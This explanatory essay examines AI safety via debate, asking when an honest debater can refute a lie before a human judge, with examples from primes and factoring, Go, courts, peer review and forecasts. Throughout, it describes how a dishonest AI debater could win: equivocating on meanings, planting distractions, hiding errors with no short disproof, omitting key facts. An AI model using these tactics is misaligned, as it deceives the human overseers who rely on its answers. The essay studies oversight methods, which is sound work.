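*Debate is efficient with your time* shows that the judge can do with even less. In its version, one debater writes out a calculation and the other points to the one step it says is wrong. If the calculation has about a million simple steps, each combining two bits, the judge reads only 20 bits to learn which step the opponent means and three more, the two inputs and the output, to check it. The paper also applies this method to the judge's own work. Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have done at the end of the debate, and Bob points to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem that a debate of polynomial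 length can decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The debaters may write far more bits, and they are again all-powerful. The count is also a poor guide to how hard the step is for a person to understand.

In both versions, the judge accepts many claims without checking them. In the prime example, the judge accepted Alice's claim that there are four primes below 8 only because Bob didn't challenge it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on an online forum, objects that this is strange to ask of a human judge, who has to treat claims about large calculations as true until someone disproves them, and so has to assume that at least one debater is honest. The essay favors having the judge assess every claim on its merits. The extra rounds would then only protect the judge from being misled, without adding computing power,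 so debate would reach only NP.

According to the essay, the theory applies to lies in ordinary language only if every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge why it is bad, and any bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The author thinks this assumption is plausible but not clearly true. Arithmetic guarantees it for prime counts, but nothing comparable guarantees it for a misleading argument about immigration policy.

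### Disproofs that nobody can find

In the prime example, Bob knew which half to challenge because he knew the true counts. For 16 numbers he could work them out in his head. For large ranges he needs a computer, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes a number of steps that grows roughly with the square root of the range. For all numbers of up to 400 binary digits, a patient judge could do the 400 additions, and a computer could do the final test quickly. But Bob would need about 10⁶⁰ steps to work out the true counts, more than any computer could perform. If Alice gives a false total, the theorem still guarantees that a winning line of challenges exists, but Bob cannot tell which half to dispute at each stage.

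The same gap appears in a simpler claim. Suppose Alice says that 8,051 has no factor below 90 apart from 1. This is a universal claim, covering every number from 2 to 89. Bob can refute it in one line by pointing out that 83 times 97 is 8,051, which the judge can confirm with one multiplication. If Bob searched by dividing by each prime in turn, he would have reached 83 on his 23rd attempt.

Suppose the number has 600 digits and its two prime factors have about 300 digits each. Alice says it has no factor below X, but the smaller factor is below X. The disproof is still one line long, and a computer can check it almost instantly, but no known method can find such a factor on today's computers in a reasonable time. Bob may even know that the number isn't prime, because fast tests can show this without revealing a factor. Barnes and Christiano use a claim of this kind in a larger example where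 a judge can't tell an honest argument from a dishonest one.

Making Alice split her claim doesn't help Bob. She can say that there is no factor in the lower half of the range and none in the upper half, and Bob has to choose the half where she is wrong. About 1,000 such choices would narrow a range of 300-digit numbers down to the factor itself. If Bob could make them all correctly, he could factor the number, which he can't do. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement about a single number and lose.

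If a lie claims that something exists, the liar has to search for an example. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number has a factor below X. She has to name one, and the judge can divide by it and see that it doesn't work, so Bob doesn't need to do anything. But if her claim is true and she knows it only from a fast test that doesn't find the factor, she can't name one either, and requiring an example counts against an honest debater.

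A comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* separates two assumptions: that the correct answer has a complete argument, broken into parts the judge can check, and that the debaters are powerful enough to find it. The commenter adds that debate requires less of the person than methods where a person has to break the question down, but more of the AI systems. The 2018 theorem proves that such an argument exists for every PSPACE problem, and it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find it.

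Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. They had hoped that a model might have learned clever ways of representing a problem that let it solve questions that would take exponentially long to reason through in human terms, then unpack only the parts a judge needed to see. They later called this hope "overly optimistic". They argue that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is close to NP except that the check may use random choices and need only be right most of the time. These conclusions have a complete argument that the honest debater could have checked with its own computing power.

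## The comparisons with board games, proof checking and scientific review

Supporters of debate also compare it with activities in which an unskilled person can settle a dispute between experts. Irving and colleagues used the board game Go, the checking of a long mathematical proof, and legal argument. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, has made a related argument about academic research. The 2018 claim assumes that a short disproof exists, that the honest debater can find it, and that the judge accepts it. None of these comparisons supports all three conditions.

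### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the grid at the end wins. Suppose a beginner asks AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game by playing against itself, for the best move in a position. The beginner has no way to judge the answer. Irving and colleagues suggest asking a second copy of AlphaZero for its best reply, then asking the first copy to answer that, and so on until the game is over. The beginner can then count the score to see who won.

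The best move in a game like Go depends on every way the game could continue, which is too much for anyone to examine. But strong players pick out the continuations that matter, so a single game between them is evidence about the rest. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play once can guess that the winner is the better player without understanding the moves. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debating system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. AlphaZero's success made them more confident that debate could produce systems with superhuman abilities.

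*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* applies this reasoning to the vacation debate, in which the passport objection to Bali fails. Red, who argues for Alaska, could instead have objected that Bali is too hot. Blue, who argues for Bali, would have answered that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Red would have replied that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue would have pointed out that it is January. If Red is good at predicting which objection is most likely to succeed, the traveller can infer from the failure of the passport objection that the others would have failed too. Otherwise, the traveller learns only that one objection failed, and Bali may have a flaw that neither side thought of.

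The comparison between debate and Go depends most on how the winner is decided. In Go, the winner is by definition the player with more points, so a player can't win by misleading the person who counts them. A debate judge's verdict is only an estimate of something outside the game, such as whether the traveller would enjoy Bali, so a debater can win while being wrong. Debaters can also say something false or vague, or rely on facts the judge can't see, whereas in Go everyone sees the same board and the rules determine which moves are legal.

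Irving and colleagues note that an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but finds it hard to say which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. They make this point about a version of debate in which the judge scores each statement separately, but it also applies to ordinary debates. An ordinary debate has no score to add up, so the judge has to decide whose arguments were better, which is more like finding the bad moves in Go than counting the points.

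Go games also end, but some can be very long. Professional games rarely last more than 400 moves, but mathematicians have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷. If two debaters had only 100 moves to settle who is winning a position, the loser might stall until the moves ran out. Irving and colleagues therefore want to let a debater claim that the debate is too short to answer the question. In Go, Alice would prove this by holding out for 100 moves, and Bob would disprove it by beating her sooner. In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

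No score settles that second dispute, and debate would be useless if the best strategy were to argue that nobody can know anything. Irving and colleagues expect to notice if debaters plead ignorance all the time, but they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

The comparison with Go supports the claims that a refutation of a lie exists and that a judge can recognise it. In a game that must end with a winner, one side can always win with perfect play, so any false claim about who is winning can be refuted by playing the winning moves, and a beginner can recognise the result by counting. The comparison gives much less support to the claim that a debater can find the refutation. A beginner in a winning position will still lose to a professional, and even evenly matched players miss winning moves.

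### A proof too long to read

Irving and colleagues imagine using debate to check a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof's first mistake is Lemma 23.8, an intermediate result on page 1729. Bob, who defends the proof, replies that the lemma follows easily from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debaters keep breaking up the disputed step until only one small inference remains. As in the prime-counting debate, this takes few rounds even when the proof is very long.

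In their example of a final inference, the debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has never heard of these terms can still see that she is wrong, because the inference has the same form as "Ann is the mayor of the capital, there is only one capital and a city has only one mayor, so nobody else is mayor of the capital."

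Naming the *first* mistake keeps Alice from moving on to Lemma 23.9 if she loses the argument about Lemma 23.8. It also commits her to accepting everything before page 1729, including Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6, so Bob can rely on them without defending them.

This puts a heavy burden on an honest critic. Suppose Theorem 14.2 is false but Alice misses the error, and she names Lemma 23.8, which is also false, as the first mistake. By doing so she accepts Theorem 14.2, and the lemma does follow from it, so Bob wins although his proof is wrong. To be safe, Alice has to check all 1,728 pages before the one she attacks. Her work therefore grows with the length of the proof, even though the judge has to check only one inference.

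Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this procedure. They asked whether people are good at checking inferences that contain words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. Their own example uses the word "unique" slightly loosely. Left adjoints are unique only *up to isomorphism*, meaning two of them may differ but have the same structure. A judge who doesn't know the mathematics can't tell that "unique" has this weaker meaning, so the other debater has to notice and object.

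*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes the transcript of an informal debate that narrowed in much the same way. Two people who knew quantum computing argued about how quickly a quantum computer can tell whether a logic circuit has any input that makes it output "true". Red, the liar, claimed to have a fast method. When Blue asked for the exact operation it used, Red described one that subtracts an amount from one number and adds the same amount to another. The squares of these numbers are probabilities, and Blue quoted Wikipedia to show that the probabilities must always add up to one. If the numbers are 0.8 and 0.6, their squares add up to 1, but a shift of 0.1 makes both numbers 0.7, and their squares add up to 0.98. Red replied that the method corrects the numbers after each step, and Blue answered that the laws of physics have to hold before the correction too.

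A judge without expertise asked questions throughout, and several other people read the finished transcript. All of them picked Blue. The debaters went off on several tangents before they reached this point. The organisers offer the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

Blue could win because physics has an exact rule that Red's method broke. Most reasoning about the world can't be checked against such a rule. Irving and colleagues point out that people routinely use complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise, and that many conclusions rest on several lines of evidence. One debater could summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the parts add up, but they aren't sure it works in general. Suppose a doctor concludes from a fever, a headache and a recent trip that a patient has malaria, but the patient actually has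 flu. Each clue is true, so a critic can't name a first mistake.

A flawed formal proof contains a first bad step by definition, so a refutation always exists. A judge can plausibly recognize the error as long as the last inference is simple. The critic has to do all the searching, and the thought experiment assumes that Alice has read and understood the proof.

### Courts

In OpenAI's summary of the proposal, Irving and colleagues compared the two AI systems to "expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". In the paper, they called legal argument a useful analogy because specialists explain details to jurors who know nothing about the field. They wanted to learn when legal arguments reach the truth and when they fail, so that they could design better debates. They did not claim that courts had already shown that truth wins. They also pointed out that lawyers, unlike AI debaters, can't choose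 which side to argue.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* looks at the comparison in more detail. In countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, each side in a trial has an advocate who tries to win by any means the rules allow, and the theory is that this brings out the best evidence for both sides. Critics of the system make several objections:

- The more skilled advocate has an advantage, whatever the facts.
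- In American criminal cases, the prosecution has more money, the cooperation of the police and forensic laboratories, and access to the crime scene.
- Advocates can keep much of their evidence secret and surprise the other side at trial.
- Trials take so long and cost so much that many cases end in a plea bargain, sometimes against the defendant's interests.
- Advocates distort the facts, for example in how they handle witnesses.

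AI developers could avoid some of these problems. If the same model argues both sides, neither side has more skill or information, and long debates cost much less when no people have to conduct them. But the distortion is harder to remove, because each debater still presents the facts in the way that helps its side. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* leaves open whether weighing two opposing accounts leads to the truth.

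Some countries use an inquisitorial system instead, in which a neutral magistrate investigates and presents the evidence. Developers can't simply copy this, because it requires an AI system with an incentive to seek the truth, which is what they hope debate will produce.

Courts also can't easily measure how often they are right, because after most trials nobody learns the truth from an independent source. There is therefore no error rate to compare with that of a debate. Juries choose between experts whose fields they don't understand, but this shows only that people can reach a verdict that way. It is weak evidence for recognition and doesn't bear on the other two conditions.

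### Reviewers and planted errors

Leike writes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that "evaluation is easier than generation", calls this a very general principle and applies it to alignment research. In a recorded talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike extends it to academic research in general. Encryption came up in the discussion there as an exception, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

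Leike's principle, which is not about debate, compares producing good research with telling whether research is good, while the 2018 claim compares making a wrong answer look right with showing that it is wrong. Reviewers may find it much easier to assess a good paper than to write one, and still miss a flaw that took a dishonest author ten minutes to add. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions peer review as one of several ways to train judges or combine their opinions.

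Researchers have added errors to manuscripts to measure how many reviewers miss. According to *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper in 1998, and no reviewer found more than five. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) studied 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They added nine major and five minor errors of method to each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. *Keep calm and carry on* adds that the papers had already passed review before the experimenters added the errors, and that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one.

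Schroter and colleagues' reviewers caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others, so it seems that some reviewers saw a major error and still didn't recommend rejection. Reviewers can also miss a problem that is plain from the text. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment with an invented manuscript in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

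Reviewers don't spend long on each paper, which may explain some of this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on average, with or without training. Two of the trial's three groups were trained, one face to face and the other with a self-study package. ASAPbio, an organisation concerned with scientific publishing, reports that both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but that the benefit had disappeared six months later. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

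*Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, a 2026 article on using AI models to check clinical trial reports, repeats the finding that reviewers caught about three of nine errors and adds that nearly a quarter of them found one or none.

Under the one-flaw rule, a critic needs only one error, and most of these reviewers found at least two. But a paper with nine major errors is easy to fault, and a careful liar would leave only one. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching that error, it would take seven working independently to bring the chance that all of them miss it below 10%. Even seven might not be enough, since reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of error. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were especially poor at spotting errors about a study's context.

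An AI debater might do better than these reviewers. A reviewer has to assess the whole paper, while a debater's success depends on finding a flaw. The debater can search for much longer than two hours, and if it is a copy of the model that wrote the paper, it may start with information about the paper's weak points.

The experimenters planted the flaws in these experiments, so the flaws were certain to exist. The results are evidence about whether critics can find them, and they are discouraging for a single human critic with two hours. They don't test whether a judge would recognize a valid objection, because no author answered the reviewers' objections in front of a judge who had to decide between them.

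## The view that it depends on the question: false answers with no short disproof

Every paper in the peer-review experiments contained errors that a reviewer could have pointed out. A wrong answer to a question may contain no such error, or exposing the error may take longer than the judge is willing to listen. Kovařík and Carey built a small mathematical model to find out for which questions the truth wins a debate.

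### A debate about features

In the model, a world is an endless list of *features*, each with a value between 0 and 1. For a photograph, the features would be the pixels. A question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features, such as how likely it is that the photograph shows a dog. The debate has five steps:

1. The debaters see the whole world. The judge doesn't.
2. Each debater names a number as its answer.
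3. The debaters take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them. They choose which features to reveal but can't misreport them.
4. The judge works out the expected answer, given the features on the table.
5. The debater whose number is closer to the judge's estimate wins, by a margin that depends on how much closer it is.

The judge knows in advance how likely every possible world is and does the arithmetic perfectly, but will look at only 2N features. The judge also treats the features as if nobody had selected them, although both debaters pick them to win.

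Kovařík and Carey assess a debate by the answers the debaters give when both play as well as possible. The debate is *truth-promoting* if those answers are exactly right in every possible world. Otherwise, its error is the largest distance between such an answer and the truth in any world. The debaters know every feature and the judge believes whatever they reveal, so the honest debater never has to search for evidence or defend it. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether a short enough disproof exists.

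If each debater has N turns and the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because the honest debater can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. With N + 1 features, this is no longer guaranteed. The error can then be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and for some questions it is ½ on average.

### Five checks that all pass

Suppose the question is whether a used car passes five checks: brakes, steering, tyres, lights and exhaust. The judge thinks each check is equally likely to pass or fail, independently of the others. In fact the car passes all five. Each debater has two turns.

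The honest debater says 1, meaning that the car passes, and reveals that the brakes and the steering are fine. The dishonest debater says 0 and uses its turns to reveal the car's colour and the number of seats. The results of three checks are still unknown, so the judge's estimate is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. The dishonest answer is off by 1/8 and the honest one by 7/8, so the dishonest debater wins. The honest debater has nothing to refute because the facts its opponent revealed are true.

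The error reaches 1 when features can take any value between 0 and 1 and the claim requires all of them to be exactly 1. The judge gives an unseen feature no chance of being exactly 1, so the judge's estimate stays at 0 until the judge has seen every feature. An honest debater who has four turns but needs to show five features can't change that estimate.

These are worst cases. If each check is equally likely to pass or fail, only one car in 32 passes all five. For any other car, the debater who says it fails can reveal one failed check, and the judge gets the right answer, so the average error across all cars is under 3%. But this average depends on the judge's expectations being accurate. If nearly every car passes all five checks and the judge thinks each check is equally likely to pass or fail, the false answer wins nearly every time. Kovařík and Carey note that failures of this kind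 could become the norm with a biased judge.

Much of the difficulty comes from two of the model's assumptions. First, the judge ignores what the debaters leave out. A judge who wondered why the debater alleging a failure never showed a failed check would probably guess the truth. Second, the debaters can only reveal facts. In the 2018 game, the honest debater could ask which check the car fails. If the liar says the tyres, the honest debater shows that the tyres are fine and wins. Kovařík and Carey agree that "commitments and high-level claims seem critical for the success of debate". So the car example shows what goes wrong when nobody has to name the alleged flaw, more than it shows a question that debate can't handle.

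### Answers that turn on the last fact

A judge cannot answer some questions without seeing every relevant fact. Suppose a hall light has five switches and is on when an odd number of them are up, so flipping any switch changes whether the light is on. Logicians call this function *exclusive or*. If the judge thinks each switch is as likely to be up as down, then after seeing four of them, the judge still gives the light a 50% chance of being on.

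In a debate with four turns each, either debater can keep the judge at 50% by never revealing a switch, because the other debater can reveal only four. The best answer for both is therefore ½, which is off by ½ whether the light is on or off. The debate about the car, by contrast, gives a wrong answer only for the rare car that passes.

The judge can also be confident and wrong. Suppose the judge believes each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, but all five are up. At the start, the judge is 95% sure the light is off. After seeing one switch, the judge is 96% sure it is on, and after a second, 97% sure it is off. The debater who speaks last can reveal either another switch or an irrelevant fact, whichever leaves the judge believing that debater's answer.

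Here too, a debater who has to break its claim into parts gives its opponent something to attack. If the liar says that an even number of switches are up, the honest debater can ask whether the number is odd or even among the first two and among the other three. At least one of the liar's answers must be wrong, and the honest debater can follow it down to a single switch. This is the method used for counting primes, and it takes about ten rounds for a thousand switches. It works because the judge can combine "odd" and "even" without understanding the switches. The judge may have no rule for combining the parts of a question such as whether an immigration policy is fair.

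### Distractions that use up the judge's patience

A dishonest debater can also raise problems that sound serious but have a good answer. Alice's passport objection to Bali would be an example if she worded it truthfully and said that ordinary service takes longer than the traveller has left. Bob would then have to use a turn pointing out the expedited service just to restore his case for Bali.

Kovařík and Carey model this with pairs of features, each an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. Before the debate, the two cancel out in the judge's estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate falls to 0, and the honest debater has to reveal the fix. If a question has many such pairs, the honest debater may spend the whole debate revealing fixes and never present its own case.

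Bob's task gets harder if his correction has several parts. If he has to show that the passport office offers the service, that the traveller qualifies for it and that a courier can deliver in time, he needs three sentences to answer Alice's one. This is the opposite of what the 2018 claim predicts, since making a misleading statement now takes less effort than refuting it. Irving and colleagues' game reduces this problem by making Alice stay with one line of argument, but only if the judge enforces the rule. A real judge who stops listening is likely to decide based on the latest unanswered objection.

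### Checking whether the last speaker wins

Developers usually can't compare a debate's outcome with the truth, but they can look for signs of error by running the same debate with the order of turns reversed, as Kovařík and Carey propose. If the judge's two final estimates differ, at least one must be off by at least half the gap. For example, if the judge ends at 0.3 when Alice speaks last and at 0.7 when Bob does, at least one estimate is off by 0.2 or more.

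In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the test worked roughly as intended. With four pixels, moving second raised the honest side's win rate by 17.4 points without precommitment, but by only 2.9 points with it. The honest side also lost more often without precommitment.

As a similar check, Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If every new statement is still changing the judge's mind at the end, the debate isn't working.

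Both tests detect only instability, and a debate can be stable and wrong. In the car example, the judge's estimate rises from 1/32 to 1/16 to 1/8 and stops there, and the order of turns makes no difference. The basic version of the light-switch debate also passes, with the judge at 50% throughout. So a large gap is good evidence that a debate is failing, but a small gap is weak evidence that it is succeeding.

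### Questions that favour the truth

Debate does better when the evidence comes in independent pieces. Two pieces are independent in this sense if, once you know the answer, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. Questionnaire replies from people who have never met are a good example, and the pros and cons of buying a particular car are often close to independent.

The judge can then weight each piece of evidence and add up the weights, subtracting those against the claim. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that a car is reliable, and each net point in favour doubles the odds. The evidence in favour has weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the evidence against has weights of 2, 1 and 1. If each debater has two turns, one shows the 3 and the 2, and the other shows the 2 and a 1. The total is 2 points in favour, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the judge is 80% confident. With all the evidence,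 the total would be 3 points, so the odds would be 8 to 1 and the judge would be 89% confident.

So a short debate comes close to the right answer here, and the order of turns doesn't matter because a sum is the same in any order. The judge may also be able to stop early, once the trailing debater can't catch up. If the debaters show their strongest evidence first, and the trailing debater's latest piece was worth half a point with three turns left, that debater can gain at most a point and a half.

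The error depends on what each side had to leave out. Suppose there are 30 minor pieces of evidence in the car's favour, each worth half a point, and two serious ones against it, each worth 3 points. All the evidence together gives 15 − 6 = 9 points in favour, or odds of 512 to 1. After two turns each, the judge has seen 1 point for and 6 against, and gives the car a 3% chance of being reliable. So even when the evidence is independent, a short debate favours a side with a few strong pieces of evidence over a side with many weak ones, and the second side is sometimes right.

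The other favourable case is a question where each further detail matters less. In guessing a house's price, for example, the city matters most, the district less and the colour of the kitchen hardly at all. Kovařík and Carey suppose that each statement halves the remaining range of one feature, and that the features can be ordered so that each can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it. If the possible answers span a range of L, the error after N rounds is at most L divided by 2^√N, with √N rounded down. This bound is a sixteenth of the range after 16 rounds and about 3% after 25.

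The honest debater can guarantee this bound alone by revealing the most important details first. The assumption fails completely for the light switches, because the fifth switch matters as much as the first.

### Random processes

Irving and colleagues had already identified some hard questions. Their method for checking a long simulation halves the disputed stretch each round, and it works only if each step has only one possible outcome. If chance plays a part, Alice can choose the outcomes.

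Suppose the question is what typically happens when someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, and Alice answers that all 100 tosses land heads. Bob can challenge any one toss, but the judge will agree that heads was a plausible result for that toss, even though the chance of 100 heads is about 1 in 10³⁰.

Bob can't win just by pointing to that number, because any other particular sequence of 100 tosses is exactly as unlikely. He has to find a measure on which Alice's sequence stands out. Counting heads is enough here, because a fair coin gives about 50 heads, and more than 65 less than once in a thousand tries. But Irving and colleagues don't believe such a measure exists for every misleading simulation. If Alice simulated an epidemic in a city, she could spread her bias over millions of chance meetings, and each total that Bob checked might look normal.

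Irving and colleagues considered two ways around this. Bob could show the judge a second, equally plausible sample that points to a different conclusion. This would reveal that a sample can't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a fair sample. Or the question could include all the random numbers in advance, so that each step has only one outcome. That satisfies the theorem, but the debaters would have to predict the exact course of a possibly chaotic process, which the researchers think the debaters probably couldn't learn to do.

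They left the problem open in 2018. The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevents Alice from choosing the outcome. She states only the probability of each outcome, which Bob can dispute, and both debaters contribute to a random number that determines the outcome.

### Averages over large data sets

A single household's income can't disprove a false claim about the average income of a million households. If Alice and Bob halve the list each round, as they did with the primes, they need 20 rounds to reach one household whose income the judge can look up. If the debate allows only ten rounds, it ends with about a thousand households still in dispute. Irving and colleagues note that even a simple statistic like this requires a debate whose length grows with the logarithm of the size of the data set.

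The judge also has to understand which households each claim covers. "The first 500,000 on the list" is clear enough, but many collections have no natural order. If the claim is about the average quality of everything written on a subject, Alice and Bob first need a way of dividing it that the judge can follow. And each of them has to compute the average for every part that comes up. (Arguments that need only a majority of their parts to be true cause related trouble, and require rules of their own.)

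### Misleading with true statements

In the feature model, every misleading argument consists of true statements. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles in which people also misled with true statements, often by dividing the problem in an unhelpful way. The honest debater did worse when it spent its turns attacking such an argument instead of making its own, so the researchers had both sides present a case at the same time before either could object.

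One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub doesn't overflow, because the air no longer pushes water aside. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the dishonest debater could switch to the reading that made it true.

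Barnes and colleagues tried to prevent the switch in meaning by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy isn't told which step is under attack, so it has to choose a meaning before it can tell which one will be convenient.

This doesn't help if every statement is clear and true but the argument leaves something out. Suppose Alice recommends a restaurant because it has excellent reviews, is cheap and is around the corner. All of this is true, but the restaurant cooks with peanut oil and the judge is allergic to peanuts. If Bob can dispute only Alice's sub-claims, he has to accept all three, and he loses.

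The extra question that Barnes and Christiano added to each round, about which answer is better, lets Bob accept Alice's three facts but dispute what they imply. The next round is about whether her facts show that her restaurant is the better choice, where he can bring up the peanut oil. The earlier rules in *Writeup* had a similar purpose. They let a debater object to an argument's structure as well as to particular claims, and the judge decided whether the claim together with the objection was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone.

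The remedy works when the missing fact fits into a short objection. If Alice quotes five favourable studies of a drug out of 50, Bob's objection is a claim about all 50, and proving it may take as long as settling any other question about a large collection. If dozens of true details add up to a wrong impression and no particular omission is to blame, the extra question may be as hard for the judge as the original one. Kovařík and Carey see the same difficulty with a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, which could be harder to judge than the first.

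Questions about what is "better" or "helpful" also allow responses that please the judge for reasons other than how well they answer the question. The forum essay *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* describes a tension between a judge's approval of solving the narrow task and approval of many other things. A debater might win by offering something more attractive than the answer.

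Holland and colleagues study selective evidence for a correct answer, so their work doesn't add to the list of questions on which a false answer can win. In their example, a debater rightly argues that a bridge is unsafe and selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, though nobody asked about maintenance.

### Which kinds of false answer have short disproofs

The table is for debaters who already know where the error is. For several of the kinds marked "yes", finding the error can take more computing power than a real debater has.

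| Kind of false answer | Short disproof? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in a group has some property | Yes | One counterexample is enough |
| Something in a group has some property, or one of several conditions fails | Yes, if the liar has to say which | The judge checks the one example named; otherwise the honest debater has to go through them all |
| There is an option that suits everyone | Yes | The liar names the option, and the honest debater names a person it doesn't suit |
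| An exact count, an average or the result of a long fixed calculation | Yes, but longer for larger cases | The debaters halve the disputed part each round |
| Whether a number of things is odd or even | Only if the liar has to split its claim | Until the judge has seen every item, the rest can reverse the answer |
| A conclusion from independent pieces of evidence | Usually | A few strong pieces decide it, unless the truth rests on many weak ones |
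| An estimate that depends mostly on a few details | Yes, approximately | The details left out can't change the answer much |
| A "typical" outcome of a random process | Not in general | Every step can be plausible when the whole isn't |
| A wrong impression built from true statements | Sometimes | It depends on whether the missing fact or faulty inference fits into one objection |
| A claim that nothing yet settles, such as a forecast | No | The judge has no fact to check |

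## Forecasts, counterfactuals and other claims that nothing yet settles

To a judge, a forecast is like the hidden coin that Irving and colleagues thought useless to debate. If Alice says a new bridge has a 70% chance of opening by June and Bob says 40%, neither can show the judge whether it will open by then.

A forecast can turn out wrong without being a lie. If Alice says 70% and believes it, and the bridge opens in September, she told the truth about her belief, and something she gave a 30% chance happened. The outcome can also seem to support a lie, as when she believes 40%, says 70%, and the bridge opens in May.

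One outcome can't show that a probability was false unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. A long record can show that something is wrong, for instance if only 40 of 100 events that Alice put at 70% happen, but it can't show whether she lied or forecast poorly.

### What a debater can still refute

Bob can attack the reasoning behind Alice's 70%, even though he can't disprove the number. The easiest target is a pair of probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose Alice gives the bridge a 30% chance of opening by June and, later, a 40% chance of opening by June and within budget. Any bridge that opens by June and within budget has also opened by June, so the judge can see that the second probability can't be higher than the first without knowing anything about bridges.

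Bob could make money from the mistake. He buys a ticket from Alice for 30 pence that pays £1 if the bridge opens by June. He then sells her a ticket for 40 pence that pays £1 if it opens by June and within budget. He is 10 pence ahead, and whenever he has to pay her £1, she has to pay him £1 too. A set of bets that makes someone lose whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests how well language models handle probabilities, notes that such bets exist exactly when a forecaster's beliefs break the laws of probability.

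Alice is less likely to contradict herself if she can see her earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore asks a model about related events both in a single conversation and in separate ones. Bob could get a similar effect by questioning a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, as Barnes and Christiano allow.

A contradiction between two probabilities shows only that at least one of them is wrong, and honest forecasters contradict themselves often. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked o1-mini, an OpenAI model that had not been told to lie, for the probabilities of events and of their opposites. On questions from forecasting websites, 58% of the pairs were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. If judges applied the one-flaw rule, under which a single flaw loses the debate, to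 every such slip, honest debaters would lose many debates.

Bob has other targets too:

- **Ignored base rates.** If 6 of the last 40 comparable bridges opened on time, a forecast of 70% needs an explanation. Alice may reply that this bridge is different, and then she has to say how.
- **False supporting facts.** Alice may say that the steel has already arrived, which Bob can check today. One prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) asks a model to list the factual questions on which skilled forecasters would disagree, and some of those may already have answers.
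- **Unjustified confidence.** Alice may be 95% sure of the opening date although it depends on four things going right, each of which she puts at 90%. The chance that all four go right can't be above 90%, and if they are independent it is about 66%.

A careful liar can avoid all of these. If Alice believes the probability is 40%, she can say 50%, quote the base rate correctly, cite only true facts and keep her numbers consistent. Bob can then object only that she has weighed the evidence badly, which is hard for a judge to assess.

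### Counterfactuals and claims of absence

The forecast about the bridge will resolve in June, so a developer could wait until then to reward the debaters. But Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028, which is a long time to wait for a training signal.

No later event can settle a counterfactual. Suppose the city hired contractor A, and Alice claims that the bridge would have opened on time under contractor B. Nobody can rerun the project to check. Much practical advice depends on claims like this. One of Irving and colleagues' example questions is "Should we interview Eve?", and if the company doesn't interview her, it may never learn whether it should have.

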